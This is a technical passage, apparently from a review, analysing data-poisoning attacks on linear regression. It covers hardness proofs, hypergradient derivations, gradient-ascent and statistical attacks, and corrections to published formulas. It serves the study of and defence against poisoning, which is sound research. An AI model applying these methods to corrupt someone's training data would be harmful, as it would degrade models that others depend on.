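$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y_i}=\frac{2}{(2+\lambda)^2}\sum_{j\text{ joined to }i}(y_i-y_j).$$

If all responses are equal, every term is zero and the attacker has no direction to move in, even though this choice does the least damage. It is also a natural starting point. Jagielski and colleagues begin from copies of training points with the response $y$ replaced by $1-y$, and in this construction, copying each clean point once sets all the responses to 1. Letting the attacker change the features too would not help there, because the model predicts every validation point exactly, so no small change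 in the weights alters the error to first order.

Starting from slightly unequal responses usually solves this problem, but not always. From $(0.4,0.5,0.6)$, gradient ascent moves to $(0,0.5,1)$ and stops, where the damage is three quarters of the maximum. The gradient with respect to the middle response is zero there, but changing that response slightly in either direction lets the ascent continue to the best attack.

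A more serious problem arises when four nodes are joined in a ring. Alternating responses, $(1,0,1,0)$, cut all four edges. The responses $(1,1,0,0)$ cut only two, but no small change improves them, because the gradient points towards raising the ones and lowering the zeros, and these are already at their limits. An attacker who follows the gradient to this local maximum does half the possible damage.

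### What the reduction leaves open

The construction uses as many poisoning points as clean ones, a poisoning rate of 50%. Lowering the rate does not make the problem easier, because with $K$ copies of each clean point the weights become $y_j/(K+1+\lambda)$ and the largest error is still proportional to the largest cut. Jagielski and colleagues tested rates from 4% to 20%, which correspond to $K=24$ and $K=4$.

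The validation points have some features equal to $-1$, outside the interval $[0,1]$ of the standard threat model. For OLS with an intercept, adding one clean point with all features and the response equal to 0 forces the fitted intercept to be zero and leaves $w_j=y_j/2$. Replacing every feature $x$ by $(x+1)/2$ then moves all the data into $[0,1]$ without changing the model's predictions. With ridge, this rescaling alters the effect of the penalty, but a sufficiently small $\lambda$ still preserves the hardness. Cut sizes are whole numbers, so a tiny penalty changes the objective too little to make a cut of $k$ edges indistinguishable from one of $k+1$.

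A limitation that is harder to fix is that the validation points look nothing like the training points, but in practice both come from the same source. If the attacker maximised the error on the clean training points instead, the sum would be $\sum_j y_j^2/(2+\lambda)^2$, and setting every response to 1 would be optimal. That objective may well be hard to maximise on other data, but this construction does not prove that it is.

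The most important restriction is that the features are fixed. The budgeted attack in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* has this restriction, since it changes only responses. In the main threat model, however, the attacker also chooses the features, so damage no longer corresponds to cuts and can exceed what any cut allows. In the triangle with $\lambda=0$, for example, placing all three poisoning points at $e_1$ with response 1 gives $w_1=0.75$ and a summed error of 1.125, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed-feature attack.

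A problem with more options is not necessarily harder, because the larger set can contain an obvious best choice. This evidence therefore leaves the complexity of the full attack open, though I would be surprised if it were easy.

It is less clear whether the problem is even in NP. In the one-point example with halved responses, the best feature value is $(\sqrt{105}-5)/8$, which is irrational and so cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits.

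### A fixed number of features

The reduction needs one feature per node, so the number of features grows with the graph. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of poisoning points grows, the response-only attack on OLS or ridge takes polynomial time.

When the features are fixed, the matrix $H$ in the closed-form solution $\theta^\star=H^{-1}g$ does not change, so the parameters are linear in the responses, up to a constant. As the responses range over their box, the parameters range over a polytope (a flat-sided solid) in $d+1$ dimensions. The validation error is convex in the parameters, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope. Each corner is the point of the polytope that lies furthest in some direction. The attacker reaches it by setting $y_c=1$ wherever $u^\top z_c$ is positive and $y_c=0$ wherever it is negative, where $u$ is a vector that depends on the direction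 and $z_c$ is again the point's features followed by a 1. The attacker therefore needs to consider only the patterns of zeros and ones that a linear rule on the features can produce.

With one feature, such a rule is a threshold: all points on one side of it get response 1 and all points on the other side get 0. For 75 points this leaves at most 150 patterns to try. In general there are at most

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

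patterns, which grows like $p^d$ when $d$ is fixed.

| Features $d$ (plus an intercept) | Patterns to check for $p=75$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 5,552 |
| 5 | about 35 million |
| 50 | nearly all $2^{75}\approx 3.8\times10^{22}$ |

The saving disappears by 50 features, so a polynomial bound for each fixed $d$ is of little use to an attacker when the model has many features. Similarly, Sugishita and Carvalho report a result by Deng that linear bilevel programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of the follower's variables is fixed. The counting argument fails if the attacker also changes the features, because $H$ then changes with them.

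### Proved results for related attacks

Two published proofs concern close relatives of the regression attack. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips training labels so that a linear classifier mislabels one chosen test point. The attacker knows that the classifier is linear but not how the learner trains it. The paper considers the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and misclassifies the test point, and proves that deciding whether this number is below a threshold is NP-complete.

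The reduction starts from the vertex-cover problem, which asks for the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph. Each node becomes a training point with label $-1$, and each edge becomes a training point with label $+1$ whose features combine those of its two end nodes with one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature. To give the test point the label $-1$ while keeping an edge's label at $+1$, the attacker has to flip the label of at least one of that edge's end nodes. In a triangle, any two nodes touch all three edges and no single node does, so the smallest successful attack flips two labels.

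Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, also study regression but consider deleting points. Suppose a study estimates by OLS that schooling raises income. They ask how few data points must be removed to bring the estimated effect to zero, and they allow the removal of fractions of a point. For $n$ points and $d$ features, their exact algorithm takes time $n^{O(d^3)}$, which is polynomial for each fixed $d$. They also show that no algorithm can run in time $n^{o(d)}$ if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, so the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to $d$ under this widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time.

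The deletion result is closer to the poisoning attack, because the learner fits the same model and the number of features plays a similar role. But its attacker removes data instead of adding it, and tries to change one coefficient instead of the overall error. Neither theorem establishes the complexity of adding points to maximise validation error.

Moitra and Rohatgi's lower bound also applies only to exact answers. They point out that it rarely matters whether a conclusion depends on 1% or 2% of the data, and they give faster algorithms for approximate answers on data that satisfy mild conditions. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives exact methods for two common special cases, including the comparison of a treated group with an untreated one. These methods run in nearly linear time and handle millions of data points.

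### A hard optimum does not protect the learner

NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best attack on every data set, unless P = NP. To be safe, a learner would need a much stronger guarantee that attackers cannot find even a fairly damaging set of points for the particular data set it has.

The maximum-cut construction proves only that the exact maximum damage is hard to compute, and an attacker can easily do at least half that damage. Setting each response to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin cuts each edge with probability one half, so it does at least half the maximum damage on average. To guarantee at least half every time, the attacker can go through the nodes in order and give each one the response that cuts more of the edges to nodes already assigned. Small attacks can also be solved exactly by brute force, since 20 free responses allow only about a million combinations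 of zeros and ones.

Research on deleting data provides evidence from real regressions. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that trying every way of dropping 16 of 16,500 points would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per analysis. Yet Broderick and colleagues, using a fast approximation, found 15 households in a microcredit trial of that size whose removal produces a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues compared several approximations on OLS and found that many miss small influential sets. A simple greedy method, which removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats, passed all their tests. Their data were not adversarial, so the tests do not show that the greedy method works on data built to defeat it.

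In a similar example from classification, Gupta and colleagues proved their problem NP-complete and then computed bounds for 15 public data sets. In one collection of handwritten digits, flipping two labels out of thousands was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a learner cannot rely on the attacker's limited computing power to stop a broad class of attacks on classifiers. Suppose a learner trains on $m$ random examples, and some bad outcome, such as an error on a particular test case, has a small constant probability without an attack. A polynomial-time attacker can make that outcome almost certain by replacing about $\sqrt m$ of the examples, up to constant and minor factors. For 10,000 examples, $\sqrt m$ is 100, or 1% of the data.

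Their attacker is weak in other respects. The replacement examples all have correct labels, and the attacker decides on each one after seeing only the examples so far. The attacker can run the learning algorithm but doesn't need to know how it works. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody had earlier shown that attacks of this size exist, but not how to find them efficiently.

The theorem does not apply directly to the attack on regression, because its attacker replaces examples instead of adding them and the training set is random instead of given. The underlying result applies to any yes-or-no property that an attacker can check efficiently, so it could plausibly cover whether a regression model's test error exceeds some threshold. But models trained on honest data would already have to exceed that threshold with constant probability. The theorem shows that an attacker can make such an error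 nearly certain, whereas the attacker in regression usually wants errors far larger than honest data would produce by chance.

Hardness can also work against the defender. An attacker needs only one damaging set of points, but a defender who wants a guarantee has to show that no such set exists, and a failed search does not show that. Freund and Hopkins describe two published studies that made this mistake about deleting data points. In one, on incarceration in the American South, the researchers ran a heuristic and reported that changing their conclusion would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6% was enough. In the other, on dictatorships and reported economic growth, they lowered the figure from 5% to about 3%.

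Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) later proved, in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, that removing 0.7% or less of the data cannot reverse the second study's conclusion. Removing 2.8% does reverse it, so the true threshold lies between the two. Their algorithm gives valid limits for any data set in polynomial time, which is compatible with the hardness results because the limits need not be tight.

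## The gradient of validation error with respect to a training point

An attacker who improves a poisoning point in small steps needs to know how the validation error changes as the point moves. Implicit differentiation gives this by solving one linear system, whereas nudging each coordinate in turn and retraining takes $d+1$ extra trainings per point and per step. The result is called the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the point, taken through the retrained parameters. Xiao and colleagues derived it for LASSO, ridge and the elastic net, and Jagielski and colleagues adapted their matrix form to regression.

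### Differentiating through the training step

Hold all the poisoning points fixed except the $c$-th. Let $\mathcal L(\theta,x_c)$ be the training loss on the mixed data and $F(\theta)$ the validation error. Since $x_c$ affects $F$ only through the retrained parameters $\theta^\star$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}F=\Bigl(\frac{\partial\theta^\star}{\partial x_c}\Bigr)^{\!\top} q,\qquad q=\nabla_\theta F(\theta^\star)=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j;\theta^\star)-y'_j\bigr)z'_j ,$$

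where $z'_j$ is a validation point's features followed by a 1. An attacker with a different outer objective only has to change $q$. For the penalised error on the clean training data, the sum runs over those points instead and $q$ gains the gradient of the penalty.

The difficult factor is $\partial\theta^\star/\partial x_c$, a matrix with $d+1$ rows and $d$ columns, because most learners have no formula for $\theta^\star$. But wherever the attacker puts the point, a learner with a smooth, convex, unconstrained loss ends training at parameters that satisfy the stationarity condition

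$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta^\star,x_c)=0 .$$

The left-hand side stays at zero as the point moves, so its total derivative with respect to $x_c$ is zero too:

$$\frac{\partial\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L}{\partial x_c}+\nabla^2_{\theta}\mathcal L\;\frac{\partial\theta^\star}{\partial x_c}=0 .$$

The first term is the disturbance that the moving point causes while the parameters stay put. The second is the parameters' response, which has to cancel it. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L$ is the Hessian of the training loss, its table of second derivatives. If it has an inverse, solving for the response and substituting it in the chain rule gives

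$$\nabla_{x_c}F=-\Bigl(\frac{\partial\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L}{\partial x_c}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\bigl(\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L\bigr)^{-1}q .$$

Mei and Zhu justify this step with the implicit function theorem. If the stationarity equations are continuously differentiable and the matrix to be inverted has full rank, the parameters are a differentiable function of the data near the current data set. The theorem does not require a closed-form solution, so Mei and Zhu could use it for logistic regression, where the penalty makes the Hessian positive definite and hence invertible.

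The order of multiplication determines how many linear systems the attacker must solve. Multiplying from the left means computing the whole matrix of parameter responses, which takes $d$ systems per poisoning point. Multiplying from the right takes a single system with $q$ on its right-hand side, and the attacker can reuse its solution for every poisoning point. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, write the hypergradient in this second form for a general class of bilevel problems that includes data poisoning.

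### The matrix form for linear regression

For ridge regression the stationarity condition is $H\theta^\star=g$, with $H$ and $g$ as defined earlier, and the Hessian is $\frac2N H$ with $N=n+p$. The moving point contributes $-\frac2N e_c z_c$ to the gradient of the loss, where $e_c=y_c-f(x_c;\theta^\star)$ is the point's height above the fitted plane. Differentiating this product with respect to the features produces two terms, because $x_c$ appears both in $z_c$ and in the prediction inside $e_c$. The factors $\frac2N$ cancel, leaving

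$$\nabla_{x_c}F=\begin{bmatrix}e_c I-w x_c^\top & -w\end{bmatrix}H^{-1}q .$$

If the attacker also controls the response, one more row is enough:

$$\nabla_{(x_c,y_c)}F=\begin{bmatrix}e_c I-w x_c^\top & -w\\ x_c^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}H^{-1}q .$$

The formula becomes clearer after solving $Hv=q$ for $v$. Write $v_w$ for the first $d$ entries of $v$ and $s_c=z_c^\top v$ for the derivative with respect to the response. Then

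$$\nabla_{(x_c,y_c)}F=s_c\begin{bmatrix}-w\\1\end{bmatrix}+e_c\begin{bmatrix}v_w\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first part of the gradient is perpendicular to the fitted plane. Moving the training point along the second part changes only its features, and this part is larger for points farther from the plane.

Jagielski and colleagues print a formula that differs from this one in three ways. With their definition of the loss, the factor in front should be $1/N$ instead of $2/n$, which affects only the length of the step. The penalty should enter the matrix as $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$, which changes the direction slightly. More seriously, the block they call $\mathbf M$ should be transposed, so that it contains $w x_c^\top$ instead of $x_c w^\top$. The two are equal when there is only one feature, so a test with one feature would not reveal the mistake.

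An example with two features shows the mistake in the printed formula. Take OLS without an intercept, a clean training point with features $(1,0)$ and response 1, a poisoning point with features $(0,1)$ and response 0, and a validation point with features $(0,1)$ and response 1. The fitted weights are $(1,0)$ and the validation error is 1. Moving the poisoning point to $(\varepsilon,1)$ changes the weights to $(1,-\varepsilon)$ and the error to $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, so the gradient with respect to the poisoning point's features is $(2,0)$, but the printed formula gives $(0,0)$. The mistake may be confined to that line, since the paper's appendix multiplies by $\mathbf M$ on the correct side.

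### The one-point example again

In the earlier example with one weight, no intercept and no penalty, $H$ is the number $1.25+x^2$ and $q$ is $2(w-1)$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}=\frac{2(w-1)}{1.25+x^2}\,(y-2wx),\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}=\frac{2(w-1)}{1.25+x^2}\,x .$$

| Poisoning point | Slope $w$ | Validation error | Gradient $(\partial F/\partial x,\ \partial F/\partial y)$ |
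|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,0.8)$ | 1.1 | 0.010 | $(-0.040,\ 0.067)$ |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | 1 | 0 | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| $(0.5,0.2)$ | 0.9 | 0.010 | $(0.093,\ -0.067)$ |
| $(0.427,1)$ | 1.171 | 0.029 | $(0,\ 0.102)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.556 | 0.198 | $(0.439,\ -0.395)$ |

Retraining confirms the first row. Moving the point from $x=0.5$ to $x=0.501$ lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.00996, a rate of $-0.040$. Checking a gradient formula against a few such retrainings, on data with more than one feature, is an easy way to catch a misplaced transpose.

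The points $(0.5,0.8)$ and $(0.5,0.2)$ do equal damage, but following the gradient from each leads to a different local maximum. Suppose the attacker takes steps of three times the gradient. From $(0.5,0.8)$ the first step ends at $(0.38,1)$, where the error is about 0.029. The gradient there is $(0.027,0.092)$, but the response cannot exceed 1, so the point moves right along the top edge and settles near $x=0.427$, the weaker maximum. From $(0.5,0.2)$ the first step ends at $(0.78,0)$, with an error of 0.107, and the second reaches the corner $(1,0)$, where the damage is greatest.

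An attacker who starts at $(0.5,0.5)$, which is on the clean line, never moves because the fitted line passes through the validation point and $q$ is zero.

Noise in the validation data usually removes this problem. If the validation response is 0.8 instead of 1, the gradient at $(0.5,0.5)$ becomes $(-0.133,0.133)$, which leads towards $(0.427,1)$, the better maximum in that case. Noise does not help when the attacker maximises the unpenalised error on the clean training data and the learner uses OLS. The clean model minimises that error by definition, so the gradient is zero whenever the poisoning points leave the clean model unchanged.

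### The ascent algorithm

The algorithm that Jagielski and colleagues present moves one poisoning point at a time:

1. Choose starting points and train the model on the clean and poisoning points together.
2. Compute the gradient for the first poisoning point and search along it for a step that raises the attacker's objective.
3. Set any coordinate below 0 to 0 and any coordinate above 1 to 1.
4. Retrain the model, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next point, retraining each time.
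5. After a pass through all the points, compare the objective with its value before the pass. Stop if the change is smaller than a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise begin another pass.

Step 3 projects the point onto the allowed box by clipping each coordinate separately, which gives the nearest allowed point. Because of the bounds, the attacker cannot rely on a zero gradient as the stopping condition. At the best attack in the example, $(1,0)$, both components of the gradient are large, but they point out of the square.

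For the line search, Jagielski and colleagues tried seven initial step sizes between 0.01 and 1 and kept the one that raised the error most at a 20% poisoning rate. They multiplied the step size by 0.75 whenever a step made no progress, and set the stopping threshold to $10^{-5}$. Mei and Zhu instead moved all the attacked data at once and fixed the step sizes in advance, at $0.5/t$ or $1/t$ in iteration $t$.

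If the attacker updates points one at a time and accepts only steps that raise the objective after retraining, the damage never falls from one step to the next. To save time, Jagielski and colleagues run different passes through the inner loop simultaneously on several processor cores. Each point's step is then computed without the new positions of the points moving at the same time, so two steps that would each help alone could overshoot when combined. Accepting each batch of steps only if it raises the objective would restore the guarantee.

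A fixed stopping threshold can end the attack too early. In the example, an attacker who starts at $(0.5,0.505)$, just above the clean line, and takes a step equal to the gradient raises the error by only about $3\times10^{-6}$. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$ the algorithm stops, although the same path would eventually raise the error to 0.029. Larger data sets make this more likely, because each point has less influence on the fit. Replacing every clean and poisoning point with 200 copies leaves the fitted line unchanged but divides the gradient for each poisoning point by 200. The attacker should therefore scale the steps to the size of the training set or normalise the gradient.

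Grazzi and colleagues prove that a related method, which uses approximate hypergradients and projected steps, converges without any assumption about the convexity of the outer objective. The learner's problem must have a unique solution that an iterative method approaches at a steady rate, as ridge regression does. The method reaches a point that is stationary to within $\epsilon$, and when the learner computes exact gradients, the computation grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$. But in the example, both maxima and every harmless point on the diagonal are stationary, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how much damage the attacker will do.

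### What each step costs

With a linear model, an attacker can avoid most of the work of retraining. The counts below leave out constant factors.

| Task | Operations | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Build $H$ from all the training points | $(n+p)d^2$ | once |
| Invert or factorise $H$ | $d^3$ | once, with occasional repeats to limit rounding error |
| Solve for $v$ | $d^2$ | after each retraining |
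| Compute one point's gradient from $v$ | $d$ | once per point and pass |
| Refit after one point moves | $d^2$ | for each trial step |
| Compute the validation error | $d^2$ | for each trial step |

Refitting takes little computation because moving one point removes one term $z_cz_c^\top$ from $H$ and adds another, so a standard formula can update the inverse directly. The validation error is a fixed quadratic function of the parameters, so once the attacker has calculated its coefficients, which takes $md^2$ operations, they do not have to go through the $m$ validation points again.

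A pass through all the points therefore takes about $pd^2$ operations for each trial step per point. Rebuilding and solving the system from scratch every time takes $p\bigl((n+p)d^2+d^3\bigr)$ operations, about $n+p+d$ times as many. The house-price data of Jagielski and colleagues had 275 features after encoding. Training on a third of 1,400 records gives about 467 clean points, and a 20% poisoning rate adds about 117 more, so the factor is roughly 860. Doubling the number of poisoning points doubles the number of operations in a pass with updates, but more than doubles it without them, since each retraining also processes more data. Doubling the number of features multiplies the operations for the updates by four and those for factorising $H$ by eight.

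These savings depend on the squared loss. A learner that uses LASSO has to run an iterative solver after every move. Starting the solver from the previous weights, known as a warm start, shortens the run, and Grazzi and colleagues found that warm starts can help in a data-poisoning experiment. They also note that finding the exact hypergradient can take a great deal of computation or be impossible, because it requires exact solutions to both the learner's problem and the linear system. For models with very many parameters, even storing the Hessian is impractical, so attackers use the approximations discussed later.

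### When the Hessian has no inverse

$H$ is always invertible with ridge regression, but not with OLS when the data has redundant columns, such as those from one-hot encoding. Jagielski and colleagues used one-hot encoding in all three of their regression data sets, and their poisoning points start with the features of existing training points, so the redundancy remains. At the start of an attack on OLS, $H$ therefore has no inverse unless the learner drops a column from each one-hot group.

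The attacker could replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of the equally good solutions, but the resulting gradient can be badly misleading. Suppose the one-point example gains a second feature that is zero in all the clean data, including the validation point. With the poisoning point at $(1,0)$ and response 0, the first weight is 0.556 and the error is 0.198, as before. If the attacker raises the point's second feature to $\varepsilon>0$, the learner fits all three points perfectly by setting the first weight to 1 and the second to $-1/\varepsilon$. The validation error jumps to zero however small $\varepsilon$ is, and a gradient cannot capture this discontinuity.

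Ridge regression replaces the jump with a continuous change. In this example, when the learner fits the first weight, it counts the poisoning point with weight $\kappa/(\kappa+\varepsilon^2)$, where $\kappa=N\lambda/2$. With $\kappa=0.01$, moving the point's second feature from 0 to 0.1 halves its influence. The gradient exists everywhere, but when the penalty is small it is reliable only over very short steps, so the line search has to retrain at each trial position instead of relying on the gradient alone.

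The derivation also treats every coordinate as continuous, so Mei and Zhu restrict their method to continuous changes and leave discrete ones, such as flipped class labels, to later work. Gradient ascent on one-hot columns produces fractional values, such as 0.4 for one neighbourhood and 0.3 for another for the same house. An attacker who has to submit valid records must round these values, and cannot tell from the gradient how much of the damage will remain.

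### LASSO's kinks

The LASSO penalty has no derivative where a weight is zero, so the stationarity condition differs for zero and nonzero weights. The gradient of the mean squared error must equal $-\lambda$ times the sign of the weight if the weight is nonzero, but can lie anywhere between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ if it is zero. As long as small changes in the data leave the signs and the set of nonzero weights unchanged, the $\lambda$ terms are constant and have zero derivative. The attacker can then use the OLS formula with only the rows and columns of $H$ that belong to the nonzero weights and the intercept, while the other weights stay at zero. The elastic net works the same way, except that its ridge term remains in the matrix.

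Jagielski and colleagues do set the penalty term in the matrix to zero for LASSO, but they print the formula with all the features included. That formula lets weights respond that are in fact stuck at zero. The difference shows up in the one-point example if the learner uses a LASSO penalty with $N\lambda/2=1.3$. The slope is then

$$w=\frac{\max(0,\;xy-0.05)}{1.25+x^2}.$$

At $x=0.5$ the weight is zero for every response $y$ up to 0.1, so the derivative of the validation error with respect to $y$ is zero below 0.1. The derivative is $-0.667$ just above 0.1 and does not exist at 0.1. The OLS formula gives $-0.667$ on both sides of 0.1.

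Restricting the matrix correctly stops the ascent from changing any feature with zero weight, even when a larger change would bring the feature into the model and do a lot of damage. If feature $k$ has zero weight, the $k$-th entries of both $w$ and $v_w$ are zero, so the gradient with respect to that feature is zero for every poisoning point. The unrestricted formula does change such features. Although it is not the true derivative, it might occasionally lead to a good attack that the true derivative would not.

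The set of nonzero weights will also probably change during an attack. Xiao and colleagues found that a poisoning rate below 5% was enough to disrupt feature selection, and so change this set. The gradient remains valid between changes, but if a line search crosses several of these kinks, the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each trial step.

### The 2018 paper's simplified gradients

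To explain where the points go, Jagielski and colleagues simplify the gradient for OLS when the attacker maximises the unpenalised error on the clean training data. Let $\theta_0=(w_0,b_0)$ be the clean model and $\Delta_c=f(x_c;\theta^\star)-f(x_c;\theta_0)$ the amount by which poisoning has shifted the prediction at the point. They state that

$$\nabla_{x_c}=\frac2n\,\Delta_c\,(w_0-2w),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial y_c}=\frac2n\,\Delta_c .$$

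Neither formula is correct in general, though a later version of the paper, which corrects an error in the defence code, keeps both.

To derive the correct versions, start from the fact that this objective differs only by a constant from the mean squared shift in the predictions on the clean data. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is $q=\frac2n H_0(\theta^\star-\theta_0)$, where $H_0=\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ contains only the clean points. The vector in the hypergradient is then

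$$v=\frac2n\,H^{-1}H_0\,(\theta^\star-\theta_0).$$

The simplified formulas require $H^{-1}H_0$ to be the identity. But $H$ also contains the poisoning points, so the two matrices do not cancel.

For the derivative with respect to the response, this mistake often matters little. With a single poisoning point, the correct derivative is the printed one divided by $1+h$, where $h=z_c^\top H_0^{-1}z_c$ is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly it can move the fit. The printed derivative therefore has the right sign but the wrong size. At $(1,0)$ in the example, $h=0.8$, so the correct derivative is $-0.247$, while the printed formula gives $-0.444$. With many poisoning points whose features are spread like those of the clean data, $H_0$ is about 80% of $H$ at a 20% poisoning rate, and the correction is again close to a constant factor. Points pushed into the corners of the box are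 spread differently, so the mistake can change the direction of their gradients as well as the size.

The formula for the features contains a second mistake. Even if the matrices did cancel, the gradient would be

$$\frac2n\bigl[e_c\,(w-w_0)-\Delta_c\,w\bigr],$$

whereas the printed version has $-\Delta_c$ in place of $e_c$. In the last line of the appendix's derivation, the prediction shift replaces the residual $f(x_c;\theta^\star)-y_c$. For a single added point these have opposite signs. If the point lies above the clean line, it pulls the line up, which makes the shift positive, but the line stops short of the point, which makes the residual negative.

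The wrong sign can reverse the direction of the step. At $(0.2,1)$ in the example, the slope is 1.124 and the true derivative of the clean training error with respect to $x$ is $0.066$, so the attacker should move right, towards the maximum at $x=0.427$. The simplified formula gives $-0.031$. An attacker who followed it from any point above the diagonal would keep moving left, towards $x=0$, where the point does no damage. Below the diagonal, both formulas would move the attacker right, towards $(1,0)$.

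The optimisation attack uses the full gradient, so this mistake does not affect it. Jagielski and colleagues used the simplified formulas to interpret the attack and to motivate a faster one that places points directly in corners.

### Do the points move away from the clean line?

Jagielski and colleagues conclude from their formulas that the response moves away from the original line, and that the features move partly away from the line and partly so as to keep pushing it in the direction it has already gone. With one added point, OLS and the clean training objective, most of this is true. The damage, measured as the increase in the mean squared error on the clean training data, is exactly

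$$\frac{e_0^2}{n}\,\frac{h}{(1+h)^2},$$

where $e_0=y_c-f(x_c;\theta_0)$ is the point's height above the clean line. Raising the distance always helps, so the response does move away from the line. More leverage also helps as long as $h<1$, which is the usual situation when there are many clean points. In a model with an intercept, leverage grows as the features move away from the mean of the clean data.

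The two aims can conflict, as they do along the top edge of the square in the example. In the corrected formula, the first part moves the point perpendicularly away from the fitted line, and the second part moves the features towards higher leverage. The verbal idea of continuing to push the line the same way is therefore sound, but the printed formula reverses the sign of that part.

The first claim can fail when there are several poisoning points. Suppose one is at $(1,0)$ and another is at $(0.5,0.6)$, slightly above the clean line. The first pulls the slope down to 0.62. The derivative of the validation error with respect to the second point's response is $-0.152$, so the attacker lowers that response, towards the clean line and then through it. The point moves in the direction the fit has already shifted, whichever side of the line it starts on.

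Changing the outer objective can have the same effect on a single point. Let the validation response be 0.8 again, and place the poisoning point at $(0.5,0.45)$, a little below the clean line. The fitted slope is 0.983, which is too high for the validation point, so raising the slope increases the validation error. The derivative of that error with respect to the poisoning point's response is $0.122$, so the attacker moves the point up across the clean line. The direction depends on the noise in the validation data rather than the point's distance from the clean line.

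## The 2018 attack by Jagielski and colleagues

An attacker using gradient ascent must decide where the poisoning points start, whether to move their responses as well as their features, and which error to maximise. Jagielski and colleagues considered two options for each decision, giving eight versions of the attack, and tested them on medical, loan and house-price data. They also devised a much faster attack that needs no gradients. Later researchers compare their own attacks with both, although several of the paper's best-known claims do not match its tables.

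### Eight versions of one attack

In every version the attacker copies randomly chosen training points and changes their responses before the ascent begins. Jagielski and colleagues tried many other ways of choosing the starting features, and to their surprise none did significantly better than copying at random. The options that they compared are these:

- the starting response is $1-y$ (inverse flipping) or $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1 (boundary flipping), where $y$ is the response of the copied point;
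- the attacker optimises the features alone, or the features and the response together;
- the attacker maximises the penalised error on the clean training points, or the validation error.

Rounding matters most when the response $y$ is close to 0.5, because $1-y$ is then almost the same number and the attacker starts with a near-duplicate of a clean point. In the earlier one-point example, copying the clean point $(0.5,0.5)$ and flipping its response gives $(0.5,0.5)$ again, and the ascent never moves from there. Rounding changes the response to 0 or 1. From $(0.5,0)$ the ascent reaches the best attack at $(1,0)$, and from $(0.5,1)$ it reaches the weaker maximum at $(0.427,1)$.

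A rounded response is always at least 0.5 from the copied point's response. If the clean responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance is 0.75 with rounding and 0.5 without. But the copied point alone determines whether the new response is 0 or 1, and the other value may do more damage.

The baseline attack, BGD (for "baseline gradient descent", although it uses gradient ascent), starts from $1-y$, optimises only the features and maximises the penalised training error. Jagielski and colleagues adapted it from the attack by Xiao and colleagues on classifiers, where these restrictions make sense because, with labels of 0 and 1, the two starting rules coincide and there are no intermediate labels to optimise. In regression the restrictions limit the attack, since a point that starts with a response of 0.5, for example, keeps it throughout.

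OptP is whichever of the eight versions did the most damage to a given model on a given data set, so it is not the same attack in every experiment. Of the six winners in the paper, five start from rounded responses, five optimise the response as well as the features, and three maximise validation error. The paper gives no rule for predicting the winner from the data.

Since BGD is one of the eight candidates, OptP can't do worse than BGD on the measure used to select it. An attacker with white-box access could reasonably run all eight versions and keep the one with the highest validation error. Jagielski and colleagues do not state whether they picked the winners by validation error or by test error. Picking by test error would exaggerate the results somewhat, because the attacker has no access to the test set and the highest of eight noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

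### The statistical attack

StatP replaces the optimisation with sampling:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data.
2. Draw points from a multivariate normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Query the model at each resulting corner and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction.

The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm, its parameters or the individual training records, but must be able to query a trained model. The black-box attacker described earlier does not need query access but must know the algorithm.

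The one-point example shows how such a crude method can compete with gradient ascent. The clean features are 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25. About 84% of draws exceed 0.5 and round to 1, where the clean model predicts 1. The attacker therefore chooses a response of 0, which gives $(1,0)$, the most damaging point in the square. The remaining draws round to 0 and give $(0,1)$, which is harmless. Gradient ascent from a random position finds $(1,0)$ only about half the time.

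Rounding to corners is a heuristic, which Jagielski and colleagues justify by observing that the most effective poisoning points are near corners. In the version of the example with halved responses, however, the best point has a feature value of 0.656, and no corner does more than about 72% as much damage.

They also say that StatP's points have the same mean and covariance as the training data, and that this is why older defences miss them. The description fits the points only before rounding. If a feature has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, only about one draw in 700 exceeds 0.5, so nearly every poisoning point gets the value 0 and their mean falls almost to zero. If the mean is 0.5 instead, half the draws become 0 and half become 1, and the standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.5. A defender would have a fair chance of noticing either change from the features alone.

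The attacks can also produce records with invalid categories. StatP rounds each one-hot column separately, so an invented house can belong to two neighbourhoods or to none. Gradient ascent produces fractional memberships. In the experiments, the attacker could submit such records, but a learner that checked for valid categories would reject many of them.

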